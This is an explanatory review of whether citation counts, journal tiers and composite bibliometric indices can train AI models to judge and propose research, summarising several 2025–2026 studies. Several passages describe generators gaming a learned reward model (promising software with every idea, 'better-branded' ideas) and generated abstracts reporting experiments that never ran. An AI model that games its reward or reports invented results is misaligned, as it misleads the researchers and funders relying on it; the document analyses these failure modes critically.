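# Can citation metrics serve as training targets for AI research judgment?

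## From citation counts to training signals

Citation metrics are statistics about the references between scientific papers. The simplest is the citation count, the number of later papers that cite a given paper. Universities and funders have used such metrics for decades to judge researchers, journals and departments. AI developers now also use them to train language models to predict which of two papers will be cited more, and then train other models to propose research that these predictors rate highly. They want the models to learn research judgment, the ability to tell in advance which questions, ideas or papers are worth pursuing (often called research taste or scientific taste). Whether models can learn it from citations depends on what citations measure, and on what happens to that measure when developers train models to maximize it.

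### What a citation records

A citation consists of an entry in a paper's reference list and a statement in the text that points to the entry. On the traditional account, which goes back to the sociologist Robert Merton, authors cite to acknowledge the work they built on. Bornmann and Leibel (2025), in *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias*, call it "knowledge flow" when an author takes a method or a finding from an earlier paper and uses it. They point out that anyone who judges research by counting citations assumes this account, usually without saying so.

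Authors also cite for other reasons. *Core Elements in the Process of Citing Publications* (2017), a review of the literature on citing, includes tracing the history of a field, winning readers over with a prestigious name, and correcting or criticising earlier work. Some authors also copy references out of habit, from another paper's list or their own last paper, without reading the work closely. A citation count gives all of these the same weight, so a paper that others cite to refute it gains as much as one they relied on.

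A large share of citations reflect no real influence. Bornmann and Leibel report earlier studies in which up to half of citations were perfunctory, meaning routine mentions that add nothing to the argument, and up to 40 per cent served mainly to persuade. *Status drives how we cite* (2020) reports a survey in which 9,380 authors classified 17,154 of their own citations, 54 per cent of which had little or no influence on them. Asking authors directly helps, since in a study described in *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019), independent readers often disagreed with authors about why they had cited something. However, the 2020 survey also offers some support for citation counts, because the low-influence citations went disproportionately to lightly cited papers. The most cited papers had therefore influenced other researchers even more than their raw counts suggest.

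Citation counts are also very unequal. Eugene Garfield, who created the main citation index, gave the usual rule of thumb in 2006 that 20 per cent of articles may account for 80 per cent of citations. In *The History and Meaning of the Journal Impact Factor*, he reported that only 0.5 per cent of some 38 million items had passed 200 citations by 2005, while one paper on measuring protein had 300,000. Part of the inequality comes from real differences in use, since a laboratory technique can serve thousands of projects and a narrow result only a few. Part comes from what sociologists call the Matthew effect, in which work and people already recognised tend to receive further recognition beyond what quality explains. Authors in the 2020 survey had found highly cited papers earlier in their projects, heard of them more often from colleagues, and read them more closely.

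### From an index to a funding formula

The citation index began as a search tool. Garfield (1955), in *Citation Indexes for Science*, wanted scholars to be able to find criticisms of a paper before they relied on it, much as American lawyers had since 1873 used Shepard's Citations to see what later courts had said about a case. As a trial, he searched five years of one endocrinology journal, more than 500 articles, for references to a famous article by the physiologist Hans Selye, and found that 23 cited it. Garfield thought such a list would help historians measure an article's influence, which he called its "impact factor". But some of the citations in his trial were perfunctory. He noticed that many of the 23 references were too general to be informative, and that several authors had listed Selye's article without mentioning it in their text.

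The Science Citation Index followed in 1961. To decide which journals it should cover, Garfield and his colleague Irving Sher devised the journal impact factor, which is the number of citations a journal receives in one year to items from the previous two years, divided by the number of substantive articles it published in those two years. A decade later, in *Citation Analysis as a Tool in Journal Evaluation*, Garfield (1972) offered journal rankings for a broader purpose, use in science policy. From 1975, an annual publication ranked journals by impact factor.

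Governments later began using bibliometrics to allocate research funding. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, traces performance-based research funding to the United Kingdom in 1986, where panels of peers judged the research. From about 2000 more countries adopted such systems, and most of them used bibliometric indicators instead of panels. In the mid-2010s the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) counted nine EU countries that distributed university research funds mainly by bibliometrics. Their formulas variously used publication counts, journal weightings and citations to individual papers. Publishers of university rankings also use citations.

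Garfield wrote in 2006 that using journal impact factors to evaluate individuals had "inherent dangers". He said evaluators should ideally read each article and judge it for themselves, but conceded that most people do not have the time.

### Why AI developers want a target

Time to read research is scarcer now that AI agents can produce so much of it. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of AI agents a scientific topic or a whole field and told them to make useful progress without stopping. Within weeks the agents wrote notes, paper drafts and formal proofs that the two researchers estimate would take them months to review. When results are this quick to produce, deciding which ones to pursue becomes a larger share of the work.

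Models are already strong at the parts of research that come after choosing a problem. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes agents studying how far a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and Anthropic counts the choice of which problems matter as a human advantage "for now". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides research taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and tests only the last two, on eight AI research tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed on average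 less than half the computing time of the best human attempt to reach the same score.

This division follows from how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts, each attempt gets a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. The method works best when a machine can calculate the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes it, the reward is often a yes or no on whether the answer was correct or the program did its job. A proof checker can test a formal proof, and a test suite can run a piece of code, as soon as the model has finished.

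*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, ranks such checks from best to worst. Proof checkers come first because by construction they accept no false step. Tests and benchmarks come next. They are reliable but incomplete, since a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Below them are learned judges, which are limited by their own competence, and last is a model's confidence in its own answer. The survey puts research taste among the tasks with no checkable signal. A proof checker can confirm a theorem as soon as someone proves it, but whether the theorem was worth proving may depend on what other people do with it over the next twenty years.

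Citations look like a way round this. Developers can pay experts to compare ideas, but experts are expensive and each brings a personal view. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that citations provide these comparisons free for millions of papers and reflect the behaviour of a whole community.

### How a preference pair trains a generator

The training data consists of preference pairs, each made up of two papers and a label marking which is better by the chosen metric. To make a pair from citation counts, a developer takes two papers from the same field and year and marks the one with clearly more citations as better. Citation counts are so unequal that a few enormous ones would have a large influence on a model trained to predict the counts themselves. Pairs reduce this problem because the model only has to predict which paper has more citations.

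A reward model, a model whose scores are used to train another model, learns from many such pairs. In the most common design it gives each paper a score and turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that the first paper wins:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

Two papers with equal scores each have a predicted 50 per cent chance of winning, and a two-point lead raises a paper's chance to about 88 per cent. When the label disagrees with the prediction, training raises the score of the paper the label favours and lowers the other's. Other designs, such as Tong and colleagues' Scientific Judge, don't use scores. Scientific Judge reads both papers, reasons in writing and names a winner. It receives a reward of 1 if the citation label agrees and 0 if not.

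The second stage trains a generator, a model that proposes new ideas. New ideas have no citations, so training uses the reward model's comparisons instead. Suppose the generator proposes four ideas and the reward model compares each with the other three. If the ideas win three, two, one and zero comparisons, they receive rewards of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the shares of comparisons won. The average is 1/2, so training makes ideas like the first two more likely and ideas like the last two less likely. Developers repeat this over many starting topics. They don't wait to see whether the generated ideas would earn citations, so the only link to real citations is what the reward model learned from old papers.

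### Predicting, evaluating and optimising

Developers can therefore do three things with a citation metric. They can predict it and check the predictions against the record. They can use the predictions to evaluate work, for example when an AI research-evaluator (a model that scores or ranks papers, proposals or ideas) helps a funder draw up a shortlist. Or they can optimise new work against the predictions, as in the second stage of training above. Prediction is the easiest of the three to do well, and success at it does not establish that the other two will go well.

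An invented field of 100 papers shows why. Fifty papers come with free software and get 30 citations each, while the other fifty come without it and get 10 each. A model that has learned only to pick the paper with software will correctly predict the more cited paper in every mixed pair, meaning one paper from each group. Suppose a funder cares about whether the findings are sound, and 25 papers in each group have sound findings. In mixed pairs where only one paper is sound, the model picks the sound one half the time, which is no better than chance.

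Suppose instead that careful teams are more likely to release software, so that 40 of the 50 papers with software are sound, compared with 20 of the 50 without. The same model now picks the sound paper six times out of seven, which makes it useful to the funder. A developer then trains a generator against the model, and the generator learns to get the top mark by promising software with every idea. If half of its ideas were sound before training, half are still sound afterwards. Software was associated with soundness because careful teams were more likely to produce both, and adding a promise of software to an idea doesn't add the care that made those papers sound.

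The funder's first failure was one of construct validity, which is how well a measure captures what it is meant to measure. Bornmann and Leibel say citations are usually meant to measure the influence of earlier work on later research. A citation that an author gives because of a famous name may be real evidence of fame, but it is weak evidence of influence. Research judgment also requires deciding whether influential work has worth, since a widely used result can be wrong. Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as the citations it is expected to accumulate over time, so citations measure it by definition, but it remains open whether scientists mean this kind of impact when they call a question worth pursuing. Bornmann and Leibel also separate noise, the random scatter in what authors choose to cite, from bias, a systematic tilt such as the preference in medicine for citing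 statistically significant results. Given enough pairs, a model can average away much of the noise, but it will learn the bias because the bias helps it predict citations.

A measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. This is Goodhart's law, and it applies to scientists as well as to the trained generator. Bornmann and Leibel quote Lawson and colleagues' remark that citations are "not merely an index; they are a target". You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, give an example from a large AI conference in 2024, where an automated assistant helped authors comply with a checklist but authors could also get past it with made-up justifications. Learned reward models have the same weakness, and *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) treats it as a limit on what training against them can achieve. A scientist who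 chases citations still answers to colleagues and writes only a few papers a year, whereas a generator in training can produce thousands of ideas, and every update moves it towards whatever the reward model scored highly.

Researchers disagree about how to respond. Tong and colleagues hold that citations are the best large-scale record of what scientists found worth building on, and that comparing papers from the same field and year makes them good enough to train on. Others would still use publication records but replace raw counts with better statistics, such as counts adjusted for field, labels for the top few per cent of papers, journal tiers, or disruption indices, which score whether later papers cite a work instead of its own references. A third group would take the target from outside publication records. One such target is the considered choices of experienced researchers, which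 *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses as its standard for judging research proposals. Another is the results of running the experiments.

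## The case for training on citations

### A community as the judge

Tong and colleagues use citations because no program can check whether a research question was a good one, and expert raters are expensive. They see citations as the judgment of a whole research community, formed over years as its members decide which earlier work to reuse and extend.

Tong and colleagues, who call their method reinforcement learning from community feedback, draw on the philosophers David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume thought that taste could have a standard if competent critics agreed with one another, and Kant described taste as a shared sense that takes account of how others would judge. Citations fit that description fairly well. The people who cite a paper mostly work on related problems, and there may be hundreds of them, so no single person's enthusiasm determines the result.

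Citations also arrive late, and *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) treats this as an advantage. Most systems that generate research ideas aim at novelty, clarity or feasibility, because a reader can judge those immediately. But an idea that looks good on the page can disappoint when someone tries it, and citations come after other researchers have had the chance to try it. The delay is hardly a problem for developers, since they can train on older papers, such as those from 2015, that already have their citations.

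The labels are also free and plentiful, but imperfect. Kale and colleagues list field norms, visibility and social factors among the things that distort citation counts, and Tong and colleagues add that some important papers go unnoticed for years. Labels with many errors can still be useful for training if the more cited paper is usually the better one and the errors don't all favour the same kind of paper. With hundreds of thousands of pairs, more than most expert panels could supply, the random errors matter little.

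### Building the pairs

Tong and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, released the first version of their work in March 2026 and have since enlarged the tests. Written out, their definition of potential impact is the sum of the new citations a paper can expect in every year after publication:

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

Here c₁(p) is the number of citations that paper p receives in its first year, c₂(p) the number in its second, and E marks an expected value. The sum may grow without limit, since people could go on citing a paper forever. Papers can still be compared, because one paper counts as having more impact than another if its expected lead settles at a positive number or keeps growing. Nobody can observe that final lead, so the labels use citations to date.

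The papers come from arXiv, a repository where mainly physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post their work. Tong and colleagues obtained citation counts for 2.3 million papers and kept the 2.1 million published by the end of 2024. They paired papers from the same subcategory (computer vision, for instance, or nuclear theory) and from a similar date. With c_hi and c_lo as the higher and lower citation counts, a pair had to meet two conditions:

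c_hi − c_lo ≥ 8 and (c_hi − c_lo) / c_hi ≥ 0.3

A paper with 20 citations can therefore be paired with one that has 12, but papers with 100 and 75 are too close. These rules produced 720,341 training pairs. Physics accounts for 83 per cent of them, computer science for about 10 per cent, mathematics for 4 per cent and all other fields for 2 per cent, so the model mostly learns the judgment of physicists.

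Scientific Judge receives only the titles, abstracts and publication dates of the two papers. During training it writes eight answers for each pair, and training reinforces the answers that earn more than the average reward of the eight. When only two answers are right, training strongly reinforces those two, but when all eight are right, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from the pair.

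### How accurate the judge is

Language models often favour whichever option comes first. To guard against this, Tong and colleagues run every test pair twice, once in each order, and give credit only if the model picks the right paper both times. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, and always choosing the first paper would score zero. Their smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 5.3 per cent before training, far below random guessing, and 61.9 per cent afterwards. Much of that gain must have come from no longer depending on the order.

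The main results are for two stronger models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model got right in both orders, before and after training on citations.

| Test | Pairs | 4B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 1,000 | 58.1 → 77.3 | 69.7 → 82.7 |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 64.7 → 80.9 | 71.7 → 83.1 |
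| Main test, trained on computer science only | 1,000 | 58.1 → 68.9 | 69.7 → 76.4 |
| Biology preprints | 160 | 53.1 → 56.3 | 65.0 → 70.6 |
| ICLR review scores | 611 | 65.3 → 79.4 | 76.8 → 88.5 |
| Altmetric attention scores | 599 | 70.5 → 82.6 | 78.1 → 86.3 |

The main test is easier than the training data. The two papers in each test pair must differ by at least 32 citations and 50 per cent, so a paper with 64 citations can be paired with one that has 32 but not with one that has 40. A high score on these pairs is weak evidence that a model can judge near ties, which are common when a funder ranks a shortlist.

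The judge can also answer from memory when the papers are old. In one example from 2010, it had to choose between two particle-physics papers, one of which introduced a way to identify the sprays of particles that heavy particles leave behind. It correctly chose that paper, but its reasoning included the remark that the method "has become a standard tool", which nobody could have known in 2010.

The 2025 papers are therefore better evidence of foresight, especially those from September to December, which appeared after both Qwen models were released. On the 194 pairs from those months, training raised each model's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, to above 80 per cent. Tong and colleagues collected the 2025 papers' citation counts in July 2026, when the oldest had been out for less than nineteen months. The judge therefore predicted early citation, which may differ from a community's verdict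 over decades.

The benefits of training also carried over between fields. After training on computer science alone, the 30B model improved by 3.4 points in mathematics, 6.5 in physics and 7.2 in the remaining fields. Gains also held when Tong and colleagues matched papers by author and institution or by topic. Although physics made up a large share of the training data, the publicly released 4B judge, *SciJudge-4B-2605*, scores lowest in physics among the four field groups, at 74.1 per cent, and highest in mathematics, at 82.8. Transfer to biology was weaker. Neither the CS-only nor the full training set included bioRxiv preprints, and the 4B model gained only about 3 points in biology, or five pairs out of 160.

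Reviewers at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, score every submission, so the judge can be checked against expert opinion. The 30B judge picked the higher-rated paper in 88.5 per cent of pairs, its best result on any test. But the papers in each pair were far apart in quality as reviewers rated it, with a median gap of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale, because Tong and colleagues removed submissions on which reviewers disagreed or felt unsure and then kept only the top and bottom tenth by rating. The judge also did well on Altmetric scores, which measure attention in news, social media, patents and policy documents, but so would a model that had mainly learned to spot popular topics.

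How much the training adds depends on the model it is compared with. In the first version, Tong and colleagues reported 80.6 per cent for their best judge and 75.7 per cent for the strongest untrained model, Gemini 3 Pro. On the newer and larger test, the best trained judge scored 82.7 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6 per cent without any citation training. That lead is eleven pairs in 1,000 and could easily be chance. General-purpose models have evidently learned much about citations from ordinary training. In practice, citation training now lets a small open model match a large commercial one at this task. It lowered the two Qwen models' scores by at most 1.5 points on any of five general tests.

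### A harder test

Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaReward*, tested Scientific Judge on material closer to what a generator produces. They had a language model reduce each paper to an idea card, which contains a title, a question, a motivation, a method and an experiment plan but no results. They then paired papers on very similar topics that had appeared within three months of each other, choosing pairs in which one paper had gathered citations at least twice as fast as the other. Scientific Judge picked the paper with faster citations 60.6 per cent of the time. That was the best score among 23 existing evaluators, but guessing would get 50 per cent.

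Scientific Judge did worse when the labels came from people. On pairs of accepted and rejected conference submissions it scored 51.6 per cent, barely better than guessing. These pairs were much closer than the ICLR pairs above, since the reviewers' average scores could differ by as little as half a point. Xin and colleagues also asked experts to choose between a human-written idea and a machine-written one in 50 pairs, and Scientific Judge's choices matched the experts' in only 20 per cent of them. General-purpose reward models did about as badly, which Xin and colleagues attribute to a bias towards machine-written text. If Scientific Judge has the same bias, that matters for training, because everything it receives from a generator is machine-written.

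Part of the drop probably comes from the format, because Scientific Judge learned from abstracts, which usually report findings, and a new idea has none yet. Xin and colleagues trained a reward model on idea cards, using citations, peer reviews and artificial comparisons. It reached 72.4 per cent on the citation pairs and 67.8 per cent on the review pairs. They conclude that a model trained on one kind of signal doesn't transfer reliably to others. That conclusion still allows for using citations as one training signal among several.

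### Predicting the count itself

Other researchers predict citation counts directly instead of using the pairs. In *MIRAI*, Li and Jacobson (2026) trained a small neural network on titles, abstracts and publication dates from a collection of nearly three million arXiv papers. A separate language model first turns each text into 4,096 numbers that represent its meaning, and the network uses those numbers to predict how many citations the paper will have after one to five years. For papers from early 2021, the predicted ranking by five-year citations had a Spearman correlation of 0.62 with the real one, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means no agreement.

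Like the pair results, this suggests that a title and abstract contain a lot of information about later citations. On 62,555 papers from early 2024, MIRAI reached 0.58 for two-year counts, while GPT-4o reached 0.34. Li and Jacobson chose GPT-4o, an older general model, because its knowledge ended before those papers appeared. The top 5 per cent of papers in MIRAI's ranking collected 36.7 per cent of all citations, compared with 23.4 per cent for the top 5 per cent in GPT-4o's. Some of MIRAI's success may reflect differences between fields, since Li and Jacobson chose not to adjust the counts for field.

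Li and Jacobson also tried to predict PageRank, a score that gives more weight to citations from much-cited papers. The correlation fell to 0.47. They explain that PageRank depends on how the citing papers fare, which is harder to infer from an abstract. This complicates the case for training on citations, because they consider PageRank the better measure of long-term influence, but it is harder to predict.

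Citations were easier to predict over longer horizons. A paper's first few citations are partly luck, and the count settles as more people read and use the work. Results from other data fit this pattern. The best method in *PreScience* (2026), a benchmark for scientific forecasting, reached 0.53 for citations in the first twelve months. Developers who train on long-run counts therefore get cleaner labels, but they have to use older papers.

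Hull and Bihlo (2025) report a higher figure for biomedicine in *ForeCite*. Drawing on a collection of more than 900,000 papers, they trained language models on full text to predict a paper's average monthly citations. Their best model reached a Spearman correlation of 0.826, but they tested it on a random sample from the same years as the training papers. A model used to choose new research would have to predict citations for later papers. When Hull and Bihlo tried this with a much smaller model, its Pearson correlation, which compares the values themselves instead of their ranks, started at 0.713, dropped to 0.631 after a month and reached 0.511 by mid-2025. Noisy citation counts for new papers may explain some of the decline. The rest would come from changes in what researchers cite, and Hull and Bihlo suggest updating such models continually.

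Hull and Bihlo also examined which words influenced the predictions. Titles and abstracts mattered most, but a model trained without them did almost as well. They see this as a hopeful sign that models can use the content of the research, though the body of a paper also reveals its topic. They call citations a "weak proxy" for impact and want such tools to assist human judgement, which is a more modest use than training a generator.

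### From judging papers to proposing them

Tong and colleagues trained a generator, Scientific Thinker, against Scientific Judge. Given a highly cited 2025 paper, the generator proposes a title and abstract for a follow-up. The training used 4,000 such papers. For each one, the generator wrote eight ideas, the 4B judge compared them all in pairs, and each idea's reward was its share of wins. Eight ideas make 28 pairs, so one pass through the papers took 112,000 comparisons. Using a small judge for that many comparisons saves considerable compute.

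Tong and colleagues took 200 further starting papers and compared the trained generator's ideas with those of the same model before training. Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, voted on each pair. The 30B generator won 81.5 per cent of the comparisons, and the 4B version won 76.5 per cent. On starting papers from later in 2025, the 30B generator won 83.0 per cent. Training also raised its win rate against the three voting models' own ideas from under half to an average of 54.2 per cent, although it still lost more often than it won against Gemini 3 Pro.

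A control run isolated the value of citations by using the same procedure with an untrained 4B model as the judge. The generator trained this way won 73.0 per cent of its contests. If 50 per cent means no improvement, 23 of the 31.5 points gained came from rewarding ideas that a model without citation training would already choose. The citation labels added the other 8.5 points, or 17 contests out of 200. On the later starting papers, they added 12.5 points.

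The voting models were asked which of two papers would have the higher citation count, not which had more scientific merit in general. The reward model was trained on the same question. Tong and colleagues defend the panel by reporting that it picked the more cited of two real papers 84.4 per cent of the time, but nobody carried out any of the generated ideas.

In one of their examples, the starting paper argued that reinforcement learning with checkable answers mostly strengthens solutions a model could already find. The untrained generator proposed widening the model's range of solutions before that training begins. The trained one proposed adding a bonus during training for exploring solutions the model is uncertain about. All three voters chose the bonus, mainly because other researchers could easily add it to existing systems and would therefore adopt it sooner. Ease of adoption is a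 real merit that a novelty score would miss. But one voter also praised the idea as "better-branded", and both abstracts reported successful experiments that never took place.

Kale and colleagues think pairs are a poor format for this purpose because they record which paper was cited more but not by how much. The two papers also usually pursue different goals, so the judge can succeed by noticing a popular topic or impressively worded results. They instead had a language model extract a research goal and an idea from each of about 100,000 computer science papers, leaving out the findings. Their reward model receives the goal and the idea and assigns one of five grades, from almost no citations a year to 40 or more. It chose the right grade 48.0 per cent of the time, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5, and was within one grade 90.6 per cent of the time.

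This removes the reported results but not the advantage of popular topics. The grades use the same cut-offs across all of computer science, so knowing which subfields attract more citations still helps predict the grade. Each paper also supplies one goal and one idea, so a model has few chances to learn which of two ideas is better for the same goal.

Using the grades as a reward still changed what the generator wrote. For each of 7,472 goals, Kale and colleagues asked three OpenAI models whether the generated idea was impactful compared with the one in the original paper. By majority vote, 30.7 per cent of ideas passed before training and 51.7 per cent passed after training with the citation reward. Training the generator only to imitate published ideas gave 26.6 per cent, so imitation alone did not produce the gain. All three models ranked the citation-trained generator first, but GPT-4.1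 passed 81.8 per cent of its ideas and GPT-5.1 only 19.9 per cent. The direction of the effect is fairly secure, but its size depends on which model judges the ideas.

Li and Jacobson used their citation predictor, MIRAI, to select ideas without training a generator on it. Their system has Claude Haiku 4.5 combine an influential older paper and a promising new one into a proposal. It repeats this with other combinations until it has 32 proposals, then keeps the one with the highest MIRAI score. They stopped at 32 because the top proposal in a larger pool would be more likely to have scored well for superficial reasons. In 300 trials, GPT-5.4 picked the selected proposal over an unselected one 48 per cent of the time and the unselected one 36 per cent, with the rest tied. The selected proposals scored higher on significance and slightly higher on clarity, but no better on novelty or technical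 soundness.

Selection by a language model worked better. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced MIRAI in choosing both the new papers and the final proposal, GPT-5.4 preferred Haiku's selections to MIRAI's by 62 per cent to 22. Haiku's selections won on all four criteria, most clearly on technical soundness. Li and Jacobson caution that language models may have similar preferences, which would bias GPT-5.4 towards Haiku's selections, and that GPT-5.4's judgments might not match later citations. They expect combining the two scores to work better than using either alone, and propose tracking the topics of the generated abstracts over time to see which attract citations.

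## The case for better bibliometric targets

Besides citation counts, publication records include the journal that accepted each paper, and developers can link them to prizes, patents and software. Researchers who accept such records but reject raw citation counts can therefore do more than adjust the counts for field. Some use the journal's standing instead of citations, and others combine many measures into one index.

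### The journal as the label

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) train models to predict the prestige of the journal each paper appeared in. They object to using citations as the target because citations build up over years, so nobody deciding whether an idea deserves attention can see them. Citations also depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks. An editor's decision to accept a paper comes earlier, and Gong and colleagues think a model should learn that judgment. They call the record of these decisions "institutional traces".

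Individual reviewers are unreliable. Gong and colleagues cite an analysis of 48 studies in which agreement between reviewers averaged 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They argue that a field still sorts its work fairly consistently when it makes thousands of review decisions over decades. This resembles the argument that citations reflect a community's verdict, except that here the community is editors and reviewers.

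Gong and colleagues sorted journals in each of eight social sciences into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. They used a language model to condense every article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results, the journal and the authors. They write that they removed the methods too, but their instructions to the model asked for the "methodological approach", and one of their sample pitches describes a two-by-two experiment. They then trained small models on between 2,094 and 5,593 pitches per field to predict the journal's tier. They tested the models on equal numbers of articles from each tier, all published after June 2025, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

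The best model in each field scored from 55.0 per cent in public administration to 85.5 per cent in psychology. General-purpose models did little better than guessing, with GPT-5.5 averaging 30.9 per cent. In management, Gong and colleagues also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, and about three of them rated each pitch. Their majority vote matched the tier 41.6 per cent of the time, compared with 59.2 per cent for the best trained model. The experts' figure excludes 31 of the 120 pitches because the vote was tied. On the other 89, two trained models combined scored 62.9 per cent, so excluding the ties does not explain the gap.

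The trained models averaged 94.6 per cent accuracy on the tenth of pitches where they were most confident. Gong and colleagues therefore propose using them to sort the clear cases and leaving the rest to human reviewers. Recent labels also helped. A model trained on management papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7 per cent, while the same model trained on a somewhat larger set of recent papers scored 58.3 per cent. Journal labels have an advantage over citations here because they exist as soon as a paper appears.

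### What the tier measures

The comparison with experts is weak evidence about who judges ideas better, because the experts and the models had different tasks. The survey asked experts to rate the quality of each idea, but Gong and colleagues marked an answer correct if it matched the journal's tier. An expert who correctly rated an idea as weak was therefore marked wrong if it had reached a top journal. The models, by contrast, had learned from 4,479 management pitches labelled by tier. The result shows that a model can learn to predict the venue better than editors' quality ratings do.

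Part of the gap also comes from where people and models draw the lines between tiers. The experts agreed moderately on which pitches were better but hardly at all on exact tiers. GPT-5.2 named the right tier for only 31.0 per cent of management pitches, but when it saw two pitches together, it picked the one from the higher tier 78.7 per cent of the time. Reward models usually learn from comparisons like these, and training on the journal labels raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the same pairs from 76.0 to 84.3 per cent.

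In some fields, an article's topic or type reveals its journal's tier. The lowest tier in psychology includes journals on religion and spirituality, ecopsychology, and reproductive and infant psychology. Two of the four top-tier journals mainly publish reviews. In economics, the best model was most reliable on the two lower tiers, which include journals of agricultural economics, cultural economics and economic history. It recognised only 46 per cent of the pitches from the five most prestigious journals.

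Gong and colleagues doubt that such clues explain their results, because untrained models stayed near chance even though they had probably encountered information about journal rankings. But the main prompts were about scholarly contribution and did not specify which journals belonged to which tier. Training on labelled pitches could teach models to link topics with those tiers. When Gong and colleagues named journal lists in the prompt in a side test, they found that models often used topic and style to guess the venue. Models trained on management also scored only 32 to 38 per cent on average in the other seven fields. This fits better with their having learned what management journals tend to publish than with their having learned a general sense of what makes a good question.

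Removing the results also means that even a perfect judge of ideas would get some journal tiers wrong, because editors decide on whole manuscripts. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a strong idea can end up in a lower-tier journal because of poor execution, and that reviewers and editorial discretion also affect the outcome.

In *Merit or networks?*, Li (2026) estimated how much these other factors matter in economics, using 6,208 working papers from 2010 to 2015. Li scored the papers' ideas with a tier-trained model, scored how well the authors had carried out each study, and measured their connections, such as thanking a journal editor in the acknowledgements or working at a prestigious institution. This is not independent evidence, because Li is one of the three researchers behind the journal-tier study and used the same kind of model.

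These measures, together with the authors' earlier record and a general-purpose model's rating, explained about a fifth of the variation in which papers reached a prestigious journal. Execution accounted for 37.3 per cent of the explained variation, connections for 24.2 per cent and the idea score for 16.4 per cent. For the top five journals alone, connections' share rose to 38.8 per cent. Among papers whose ideas the model rated only "fair", 1.9 per cent of those by unconnected authors reached the top five, compared with 14.1 per cent of those by highly connected authors.

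Li admits a circularity, since the idea score comes from a model trained to predict journal tiers. But connected authors still had an advantage when Li compared papers that were rated alike by a general-purpose model never trained on tiers. Editors may know something about a colleague's project that the text does not convey, so the advantage need not be favouritism. This is consistent with Li's finding that papers that thanked editors later received more citations.

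The objection that citations partly reflect prestige and networks also applies to journal tiers, which are themselves a measure of journal prestige. Removing names from pitches keeps a model from learning who knows an editor, but it can still learn which topics and phrasings well-connected authors prefer. Citations also influence the tiers, because in seven of the eight fields Gong and colleagues checked the experts' sorting of journals against evidence that included citation-based impact factors.

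Journal tiers and citations reward somewhat different things. Li found that execution predicted later citations about five times as strongly as the idea score did, and concluded that the idea score captures what top journals accept more than what other researchers cite. Developers therefore have a reason to try combining measures.

### An index of taste

In *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) score each paper from 0 to 100 on seven measures and take the weighted average, which they call the Academic Taste Index. They built the benchmark to test how well language models judge papers in physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology, medicine and finance, and they hope automated research systems will use it to choose between ideas.

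| Dimension | What the score uses | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Citation dynamics | Citation count | 29.5% |
| Journal impact | Mainly the journal's impact factor | 15.3% |
| Conceptual innovation | Number and range of concepts and topics | 12.9% |
| Knowledge breadth | Number, variety and age range of references | 11.8% |
| Semantic novelty | Mainly distance in meaning from other papers | 11.6% |
| Team collaboration | Number of authors and countries | 10.1% |
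| Disruptiveness | Mainly the disruption index | 8.9% |

Team size and journal prestige thus make up a quarter of "taste", and having many authors in many countries counts for more than disrupting earlier work. One paper in the benchmark, a 1998 study of cooling trapped atoms, scores 79.2 for disruptiveness, 13.8 for team collaboration and 46.4 overall. With the maximum collaboration score, the same paper would have scored 55.1 overall, above the benchmark's average of 53.3.

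The weights come from the records themselves. Gao and colleagues took 998 papers in quantum physics and trained models to predict citation impact from the other six dimensions, then did the same for journal impact. Each analysis gives every dimension an importance, meaning its share of the work of prediction. Five dimensions receive the average of their two importances. Citation dynamics takes its importance in predicting journal impact, and journal impact takes its importance in predicting citations. The results add up to 128.86 per cent, so Gao and colleagues scale them down to 100. For team collaboration the calculation is:

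(4.24% + 21.73%) / 2 = 12.99%, and 12.99 / 128.86 = 10.1%

This makes the index circular as a measure of research value. Citations and journal prestige supply 44.8 per cent of it directly. The other dimensions get their weights from how well they predict those two outcomes, so a sign of good research that neither citing authors nor editors noticed would get almost no weight. The index may contain more information than a citation count, but it still defines a good paper by citations and journal prestige.

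The method also has statistical problems. Importances add up to 100 per cent however poorly a model predicts, and the journal-impact model explained only 17 per cent of the variation in its test papers. The large weight on citations and most of the weight on team size came from that weak model. Importance also doesn't show whether an effect is positive or negative, so a dimension that predicted fewer citations would still add to a paper's score. Gao and colleagues list using quantum-physics weights in all six disciplines as a main limitation, and plan to add judgments by human experts.

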